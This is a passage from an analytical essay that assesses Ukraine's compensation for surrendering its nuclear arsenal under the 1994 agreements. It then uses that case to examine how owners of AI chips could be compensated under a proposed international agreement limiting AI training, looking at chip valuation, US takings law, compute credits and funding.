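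There is more reason to doubt the payment for the tactical warheads. The two governments agreed on a range for the write-off in February 1994, but Zvarych dates the agreement on $450 million to 1997, a year after Ukraine sent its last warhead. Almost $200 million of this was debt from Russian loans to the Ukrainian government. The other $250.71 million was debt for oil and oil products that Roskontract and several unidentified Russian firms had supposedly supplied in 1993 and 1994.

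In 2002 Ukraine's Finance Ministry told an earlier parliamentary commission that it had not written off this oil debt and had no documents showing that the oil had arrived. Kostenko, Ukraine's former chief negotiator, adds that the institutions due to receive the oil were soon reorganised or closed. If the oil never arrived, more than half of the compensation consisted of cancelling a fictitious debt. The oil may also have arrived and the paperwork disappeared, which would not be surprising in Ukraine in the 1990s.

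Russia therefore seems to have kept its promise to supply fuel in return for the strategic warheads, though the final tonnage is unknown. It agreed to compensation for the tactical warheads that was within the promised range, but nobody has shown that Ukraine received that much.

### What the critics say was left unpaid

Critics of the deal think Ukraine should have received many times more. According to Zvarych, the 2019 commission valued the nuclear material at $68.7 billion, or about $1 billion per tonne. This is over forty times what the United States agreed to pay Russia, which expected about $12 billion for 500 tonnes, so the commission's figure was not based on the market price of reactor fuel.

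The estimate of at least $100 billion for the launchers and infrastructure is closer to a replacement cost. Ukraine could not have sold missile silos to anyone, though the figure may be a reasonable guess at what the Soviet Union spent. The same problem applies to the bombers. Zvarych gives the price of a modern Tu-160 as over $250 million, yet Ukraine transferred eight of them, three Tu-95s and 575 cruise missiles for a total of $275 million in relief on the gas arrears of Naftogaz, a Ukrainian company.

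Mykhailo Honchar, a security analyst and former air force officer, told Zvarych that Ukraine could not have sold the bombers elsewhere, except perhaps to Iraq or Libya, which were under sanctions. Russian factories made and repaired the aircraft, and few buyers want a bomber without spare parts. Russia paid a low price because it was in effect the only customer.

Kostenko's complaint about processing is harder to dismiss. He says that the American company General Atomics proposed building a plant at Zhovti Vody, in central Ukraine, to turn weapons uranium into reactor fuel. In Espreso's *Ukraine's attempt to acquire nuclear status will lead to sanctions*, he describes a gradual joint programme with the United States. Ukraine could then have measured the uranium itself and developed a fuel industry. However, somebody would still have had to dismantle the Russian-designed warheads, and both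 Moscow and Washington wanted that done in Russia. General Atomics' proposal did not mean that either government had agreed to the plan.

He also doubts that Russia destroyed what it received. In November 1992 Russia let him visit a plant in the Urals that was supposedly dismantling Ukraine's tactical warheads. He told The Ukrainian Week that workers there destroyed only the casings and that he later learned the uranium and plutonium parts had gone into new Russian weapons. He does not identify his source for the second claim. If he is right, Russia got usable weapons material for the price of reactor fuel.

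Dismantling also involved costs that were not covered. Kostenko, citing American experts, puts the total at $6 billion, when Ukraine's annual budget was about $10 billion. He says Ukraine even supplied the TNT for blowing up the silos. This complaint does not depend on how the warheads are valued, since an owner who has to pay to give something up is worse off by that amount.

### An expensive arsenal with a short life

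Defenders of the deal reply that Ukraine lost much less by giving up the arsenal than the arsenal would have cost to build. If keeping the weapons would have brought a benefit *B* at a cost *K*, Ukraine lost *B* − *K* by giving them up. If *K* was greater than *B*, Ukraine gained from disarming even without compensation.

Volodymyr Horbulin gives one of the strongest defences in *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine*. As head of Ukraine's space agency, he spent more than thirty hours in the mid-1990s arguing for disarmament before Rada commissions. The warranties on some warheads had begun to expire in 1993, and a few warheads were heating up. The warranties on 36 of the 46 SS-24 missiles would expire in 1999 and the rest in 2002.

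Horbulin recalls a hearing at which one deputy repeatedly demanded that Ukraine keep the arsenal. Kuchma offered to put a missile in the man's yard, without maintenance, and asked whether he would feel safe. Horbulin also says that no director of a large defence company wanted to keep the weapons. Giving them up allowed Ukraine to join the international agreement on missile technology on equal terms, which helped its space industry survive.

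Horbulin estimates that acquiring nuclear weapons now would cost Ukraine tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars. His estimate is as high as the critics' valuations, but he uses it to argue against rearming. The two arguments are consistent, because the arsenal could be very expensive to replace and still not be worth replacing.

Bombers were costly too. Honchar points out that crews have to fly them several times a year, using hundreds of tonnes of fuel, and that few people in the 1990s expected an attack. He thinks Ukraine scrapped most of its fleet out of desperation, not malice.

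That expectation is the weak point in the defence, which assumes a realistic figure for *K*, the cost of keeping the weapons, but a very low one for *B*, the benefit of keeping them. In 2011 few people saw a risk of major war between Ukraine and Russia, so Pifer could still ask what security purpose the weapons would have served.

### Why payment for uranium could not replace security

The value of the arsenal's protection can be estimated by multiplying the cost of a war to Ukraine by how much the arsenal would lower the chance of one. The Rada's commission put the economic damage from Russia's aggression at over $100 billion by 2019. At that cost, lowering the chance of war by one percentage point would have been worth over $1 billion, which is more than the illustrative value of all the uranium in the strategic warheads. This calculation leaves out deaths and the damage since 2022.

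It is far from certain that *q* was positive. Kostenko thinks it was very large. In openDemocracy's *West ‘closed door’ on Ukraine after nuclear disarmament, says key negotiator*, he says that Russia would never have considered conquering a Ukraine with "even one nuclear warhead". But a warhead built in 1991 with a service life of 15 years would have expired in 2006, eight years before Russia seized Crimea. To have a reliable deterrent in 2014, Ukraine would have had to build new warheads while under sanctions and next to a hostile Russia. The Brookings Institution said in its 2014 retrospective that trying to keep the weapons would have led to a crisis in which Ukraine faced Russia alone. If so, keeping the arsenal might have made war more likely.

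Whichever view is right, the price of reactor fuel does not depend on *q* or *D*, and would have been the same if Ukraine's neighbours had posed no threat. A fixed payment also does not grow if the danger does. Ukraine needed something more like insurance, which pays out when the loss occurs. Russia was the main payer but also the country Ukraine most feared, which made it an odd source of either compensation or insurance.

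A larger sum could have bought conventional arms, but Ukrainian governments might not have spent it on them. Horbulin admits that Ukraine neglected its defences after disarming, unlike South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons at about the same time and rearmed with modern equipment. A Ukrainian general quoted by the commission said that by early 2014 Ukraine's combat-ready forces had shrunk to eight battalions, three air squadrons and eight ships, with about 5,000 personnel.

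The assurances were also much harder to enforce than the fuel deliveries. Ukraine needed Russia to respect its borders indefinitely, but after June 1996 it had no more warheads to withhold.

### Russia breaks its assurances

In a Brookings retrospective published on 13 January 2014, Pifer called the Trilateral Statement a "win-win-win outcome" and remarked that Kyiv had never invoked the Budapest Memorandum, even when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013. Within weeks Russia seized Crimea by military force, and it then backed armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it began a full-scale invasion. These actions broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from using force.

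Serhiy Zgurets, a Ukrainian defence analyst, told Zvarych that Russia was also using the Tu-160s it got from Ukraine in the war against Ukraine, and that they made up half of its fleet of 16. He added that Russia had fired old cruise missiles it got from Ukraine, with empty warheads, as decoys for air defences.

Ukraine gave up the weapons partly in return for promises about its security, and the bargain failed Ukraine on that point when Russia invaded twenty years later. The invasion does not mean that Russia cheated Ukraine over the uranium, since Russia could have supplied all the fuel it owed and still invaded.

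Participants have since disagreed about whether the mistake lay in disarming or in the terms. Strobe Talbott, who had negotiated for the United States, wrote with Maggie Tennis in January 2019 that the Western response to Russia's breach was "disturbingly weak". They argued in the article, which UNIAN summarised, that Ukraine's sacrifices had made the United States and the West safer and that Washington owed it more help. Their argument relies on the fourth standard, the gain to those who wanted the weapons gone. Horbulin still defended disarmament in the fifth year of the war. He found one serious flaw in the memorandum, which was that it was a political document and not a legal one, so the signatories could interpret their duties as they liked.

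Ukraine's leaders criticized the disarmament deal more harshly as the danger grew. On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky threatened to treat the memorandum as void unless Ukraine received security guarantees. In *Глава 7. Украина*, the Russian analysts Зубенко, Никулин and colleagues (2024) take him to have meant that Ukraine might reconsider its non-nuclear status. They also record that his foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, later called giving up the weapons a mistake.

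Kostenko calls the agreement with Russia "high treason", but he does not want Ukraine to acquire nuclear weapons again. He told the Kyiv Independent that doing so would bring sanctions, and asked who would then supply Ukraine with shells and air-defence missiles. In August 2025 he told RBC-Ukraine that inexperience in government and the communist majority in parliament had strongly influenced the country's first years.

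On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called it "a piece of paper" that had become synonymous with failure. He said Ukraine would not accept "empty pledges" again in any peace settlement with Russia, according to Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025).

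## Compensating owners of AI chips placed under international control

Ukraine gave up material that other governments considered dangerous and accepted payment in a safer form of the same material. Under some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence, the companies, universities and governments that own AI chips (the specialised processors used to build and run AI systems) would have to make a similar concession. They would have to keep their chips where foreign inspectors could watch them, and some owners would lose the most profitable use of their chips.

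No published proposal appears to apply the 1994 exchange to chips, so the comparison below is original analysis. The nearest precedent is an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares chips and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants. Both can lead to safe or harmful products, need large investments, and come in measurable grades, such as operations per watt for chips and enrichment for uranium. These similarities concern the materials, and payment raises separate problems.

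### What the draft agreement would do with the chips

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban the largest training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the draft measures its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

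Inspectors can enforce this only if they know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI developers use. The chips may be in one place or work together over a fast network. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities open to inspection. After that, owners would need approval to move chips and supervision to scrap them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and lists this kind of consolidation under only this draft.

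Chip owners would keep more than Ukraine did. Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is and keep running existing models under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. They are probably right about a company that already rents out its chips, but less so about a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patients' records in the building.

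An appendix to the draft gives a slower timetable than the 120 days in the main text. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Monitoring of the smallest covered clusters might not begin until the second year. The difference between the two timetables would affect any payment based on the chips' value at the time.

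The draft discusses payment only briefly. One sentence suggests that the United States might consolidate chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner. The appendix adds that governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them and offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent people from repairing them in secret.

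*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move small numbers of chips into large data centres. A government could partly achieve this consolidation by offering researchers cheap public computing, so that they would not need to own chips.

Some of these inducements, such as free electricity, would be small. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 1,000 of them running continuously use about 6.1 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $490,000, less than 2 percent of what the chips cost in 2025. Free electricity might persuade an owner who was almost willing to move, but it would not compensate one who stood to lose half the value of the chips.

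### Who would be entitled to payment

In 1994 the three presidents avoided deciding who owned the warheads by promising compensation for uranium "located on their territories". Most AI chips have an undisputed owner, so governments would have less need for such wording. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

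Smuggled chips would raise an ownership dispute similar to the one in 1994. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Washington could argue that the holders never had a right to them, and Beijing could answer that they are Chinese property. Inspectors would need the chips in the register whichever government was right. The coalition could therefore pay whoever registered a chip and handed it over, without ruling on how it got there. Paying $31,000 for each smuggled chip would cost between $3.1 billion and $31 billion in total.

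Paying full price for smuggled chips would reward people who broke American export law, but paying nothing would encourage them to hide the chips. A lower rate for chips without sales records might be a good compromise.

Several parties may also have a claim on one chip, including a lender who holds it as security and a customer who has rented it for years. Courts can settle such disputes after the chips have moved. American law already allows this for land. The government deposits its estimate of the compensation with a court and takes title at once, and the claimants argue over their shares afterward. Russia and Ukraine had no court to settle their disputes, which is why vague wording was so useful to them.

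### What American law would require

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". How much a chip owner could claim under it depends on whether the government seized the chips or only restricted their use.

Courts are strictest about physical seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation for the part of their crop it ordered them to set aside, even though they kept a right to some of the proceeds. The rule applies to movable goods as well as land, so the government would clearly have to pay for chips it confiscated. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay if it made owners move their chips to a supervised building but let them keep title and remote use.

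Inspections raise a similar doubt. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court found that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but it distinguished this from inspections that a government requires as a condition of a licence. Congress could try to use that exception by licensing data centres and making inspections a condition of the licence.

A ban on large training runs would be a regulation, and the government usually doesn't compensate owners for losses caused by regulation. Under *Penn Central* (1978), courts weigh how much the owner loses, what she could reasonably have expected when she invested, and the character of the government's action. Owners have lost some cases even when the restriction was severe. During the Second World War the government ordered gold mines to stop work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the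 Court refused the owners compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines. The Court also remarked in 1992 that owners of commercial goods should be aware that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

Suppose the ban halves the value of every chip. If the government buys a start-up's 1,000 chips, the start-up could claim their market value. A cloud company that keeps 100,000 chips under monitoring could lose a hundred times as much and receive nothing. Similarly, under the 1994 deal, Russia paid for the uranium in the warheads, but nobody paid for their value as weapons.

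Just compensation normally means the market value on the date of the taking. The Court has long held that compensation depends on what the owner lost, so the owner could not claim a share of the safety that everyone else gained. This is the owner's loss standard, one of the four applied to Ukraine's warheads, though courts usually ignore lost business.

Another rule excludes price changes that the government's own project causes. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Court excluded a rise in land values caused by the project the government was buying the land for. In a 1961 case involving a Virginia power company, it explained that the government also may not profit from a fall in value that its plans have caused. By this reasoning, an owner whose chips lost value because of the agreement should receive the earlier, higher price.

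The government could reply that the ban and the seizure were separate acts, since a general ban on large training runs would lower the price of chips even if nobody had to move them. *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) would support this reply. In that case, the Court allowed the government to pay the legal ceiling price for black pepper it had requisitioned during the war, although the owner considered the pepper worth more. The owner has the better argument if one treaty imposes both the ban and the seizure, but the outcome is hard to predict.

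### An ageing asset with a public price

Chips are easier to value than warheads in one respect, because anyone can count them and look up their performance. The draft's register would also record their type, quantity and serial numbers. Ukraine, by contrast, had to trust Russia's figure for the uranium in each warhead.

AI chips also have a market, though estimates of their price differ. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Scher's August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gave $200,000 to $300,000 for eight H100-equivalents, or $25,000 to $37,500 each. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price at $40,000.

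The date matters at least as much as the source because chips, unlike uranium, lose value as better ones appear. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of a given amount of chip performance at roughly 30 percent a year. If used chip prices fall at the same rate, a $31,000 H100 would be worth $21,700 after one year and $15,200 after two. If the authorities did not reach an owner's small cluster until the second year, that owner could therefore receive about half as much as one who came forward at the start.

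The ban would change the price again. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under 12 days, by the draft's figures. Owners who had bought that many chips to train large models would want to sell them or rent them out, and the price would fall.

Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the draft's measures. A cap would put upward pressure on the price of existing chips, because they would be scarcer and become outdated more slowly. The price would probably fall at first, but it might later recover.

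The 1994 negotiators could use the price in the American contract for Russian uranium. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips and banned their most profitable use would have no such outside price after the ban, because its own rules would largely determine the market. It would do better to use an average price from before the negotiations became public. It would also need a cut-off date for ownership. If governments promised the 2025 price to everyone, a speculator could buy a two-year-old H100 for $15,200 and hand it in for $31,000.

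### Cash or computing time

Russia compensated Ukraine with reactor fuel, a safe form of uranium. The equivalent for chips would be computing time in a monitored facility, which owners could use for inference and small training runs. Scher sees a similar exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where access to nuclear power served "as sort of compensation" to countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons.

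The comparison is imperfect because blending changes the uranium itself, whereas a chip in a monitored building is unchanged. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might be able to use its existing chips quickly. Computing time is safe compensation only while the monitoring works.

Like the 1994 formula, a promise of computing time could be a promise of a quantity, less costs. Let *Q* be the chip-hours that the owner would have got from her own chips, *r* the rental price of an hour and *c* the cost of supplying it, including electricity, space, repairs and staff. If the facility deducts its costs in hours, she receives

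*N* = *Q*(1 − *c*/*r*) free chip-hours.

Suppose a company bought 1,000 H100s for $31 million in 2025, and the ban takes effect a year later. The chips have three years of useful life left and would have been in use 70 percent of the time, so *Q* is 18.4 million chip-hours. Before the ban, a chip-hour rents for $1.80 and costs $0.60 to supply. The remaining $1.20 per chip-hour totals $22 million over three years, close to the $21.7 million that the year-old chips would sell for.

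The ban then lowers the rent by a third, to $1.20. This halves the margin, from $1.20 to $0.60, and so halves the value of the chips. All these figures except the 2025 price and the rate of ageing are assumptions, and the calculation ignores interest.

| Payment | Calculation | Value after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the 2025 price | 1,000 × $31,000 | $31.0 million |
| Cash at the market price just before the ban | 30 percent off for age | $21.7 million |
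| Cash at the market price just after the ban | Half the previous sum | $10.9 million |
| Credits, using the rent before the ban | 12.3 million hours at $1.20 | $14.7 million |
| Credits, using the rent after the ban | 9.2 million hours at $1.20 | $11.0 million |

The same chips are worth from $10.9 million to $31 million, depending on the date and the form of payment. Paying the 2025 price would overcompensate the company, because the chips would have lost $9.3 million in value from a year of ageing even without a ban. The price just before the ban best measures what the company lost because of the agreement.

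Credits calculated after the ban are worth almost exactly as much as cash paid then. Credits protect the company only partly, and only if it fixes the number of hours before the ban. Ukraine had the same interest in a high uranium price.

The market price matters much less to an owner who wants to use the computing time herself. A university that planned to run 18.4 million chip-hours of permitted work could keep its chips in the monitored facility, pay the $0.60 an hour it would have spent anyway, and do the same work. This is essentially the draft's offer of remote access. It would suit the university well, but an investor who meant to sell the chips would still lose half their value, and a company that had bought them for a large training run would receive hours it could not use for that run.

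A mixed scheme could let owners choose between cash, at the chips' price before the ban, and remote access to their own chips. Remote access would probably cost governments less, and many universities might prefer it.

### Instalments and advances

Russia and Ukraine exchanged fuel for warheads in stages because neither could sue the other. A chip owner in a country with reliable courts could sue for unpaid cash compensation, so she would not need a staged exchange. Credits for computing time would be riskier for her than cash. Under the draft, she would have to move her chips within 120 days, but the facility would supply the computing time over three years. Soon after the move, she would be relying on the facility's operators, who would already have her chips, to provide most of what she was owed.

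Moving the chips in ten batches of 100 would not help much, because the last batch would still leave long before she had used most of the credits. It would also split up a cluster whose chips may be most valuable when used together. She would be safer if she kept ownership of the chips until the facility had supplied all the hours. The draft presumes approval for sales between members of the agreement, so she could sell the chips to another monitored user if the facility did not supply the hours. The contract could also require the facility to pay cash for any missing hours at the pre-ban price.

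Instalments make more sense between governments. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the project describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction, includes a joint American and Chinese system for controlling chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they produce. A coalition could release these benefits in stages as a country registered its clusters. The draft agreement requires an updated register every 90 days, so an instalment could follow each update.

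A country in this position would gradually lose leverage, as Ukraine did. Once inspectors were monitoring all its clusters, it could withhold only its continued membership. Leaving would be expensive because the draft's withdrawal article would make the country either send its covered clusters abroad, to a place the coalition's leading members approved, or disable them permanently, and provides no payment for them.

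The American advance of 1994 dealt with Russia's shortage of cash. A government with few secure data centres might also be short of cash, because it would have to prepare buildings, install tamper-proof cameras and limit data traffic before it could offer anyone computing time. A richer government or a development bank could lend it the money and be repaid from the data centres' earnings.

This would be riskier than the loan to Russia. The United States could recover the $60 million from its own uranium purchases, whereas a lender to a computing facility would need someone else to commit to buying chip-hours. Without that commitment, the ban could reduce the earnings meant to repay the loan, as in the example above.

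### The size of the bill and who would pay it

Compensation for chips could cost hundreds of times as much as the uranium in Ukraine's warheads. The table multiplies Epoch AI's chip count by the $31,000 price. The estimate is very rough, because the count mixes older chips with newer, more expensive ones, and companies have kept buying chips since.

| What governments pay for | Chips | Bill |
|---|---|---|
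| Every chip, at the 2025 H100 price | 20.2 million | $626 billion |
| Half the value of every chip after a year's ageing | 20.2 million | $219 billion |
| Only chips of smaller and unknown owners outside China, at the 2025 price | 3.36 million | $104 billion |

The largest cloud companies together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Buying every chip in Epoch AI's count would cost a sum on the same scale.

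The draft would not require such a purchase, since the largest data centres would stay in private hands. The last row is closer to what governments might actually buy, but even that is probably too high, because many smaller owners would accept remote access. The second row is the most politically awkward, because American law would mostly leave the loss it shows with the owners. They include some of the richest companies in the world, which would have the means and motive to oppose the agreement. Governments might pay them something to get the agreement adopted.

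Scher notes that an earlier ban, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, affected a much smaller industry. He puts the market for the main chemicals, CFCs, at about $10 billion at the time, and the value of Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares a yearly market with the value of a whole company. But the largest cloud companies' capital spending for one year is still dozens of times the CFC market.

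The Montreal Protocol offers a model for compensating poorer states. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance. In 1999 the fund promised China $150 million to end its CFC production over about ten years, with each year's payment depending on verified cuts. Much as in the 1994 deal, an outside party paid and the compensation came in instalments.

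The draft AI agreement has no clear equivalent. The United States and China would at first finance the coalition's regular budget, but compensation programmes are left to individual governments. If a university in a poor country had 64 H100s, its equipment would be worth about $2 million at 2025 prices. The United States could easily pay that, but the university's own government might not be able to.

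Such small holdings matter under the draft's assumptions, because a cluster of 100 H100s could reach the prohibited amount of training in 117 days. Still, a country with a few hundred chips would have much less bargaining power than Ukraine had with 1,900 warheads. Astral Codex Ten calls the benefits for other countries "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, because those countries cannot do much with AI by themselves. If the leading powers take that view, poorer states may get whatever those powers choose to give them.

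A fund would also have to decide whether to pay the country where a chip is located or the company that owns it. The Takings Clause protects foreigners who own property in the United States. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1931, in a case about shipbuilding contracts that the government had requisitioned from a Russian company. Many investment treaties also require a state to compensate foreign investors whose property it takes. A poor country that seized an American company's chips to comply with the agreement could therefore owe that company money. If the fund followed the 1994 rule and paid according to location, the country could pass the payment on to the company instead of meeting the claim from its own budget, though it would gain nothing for itself.
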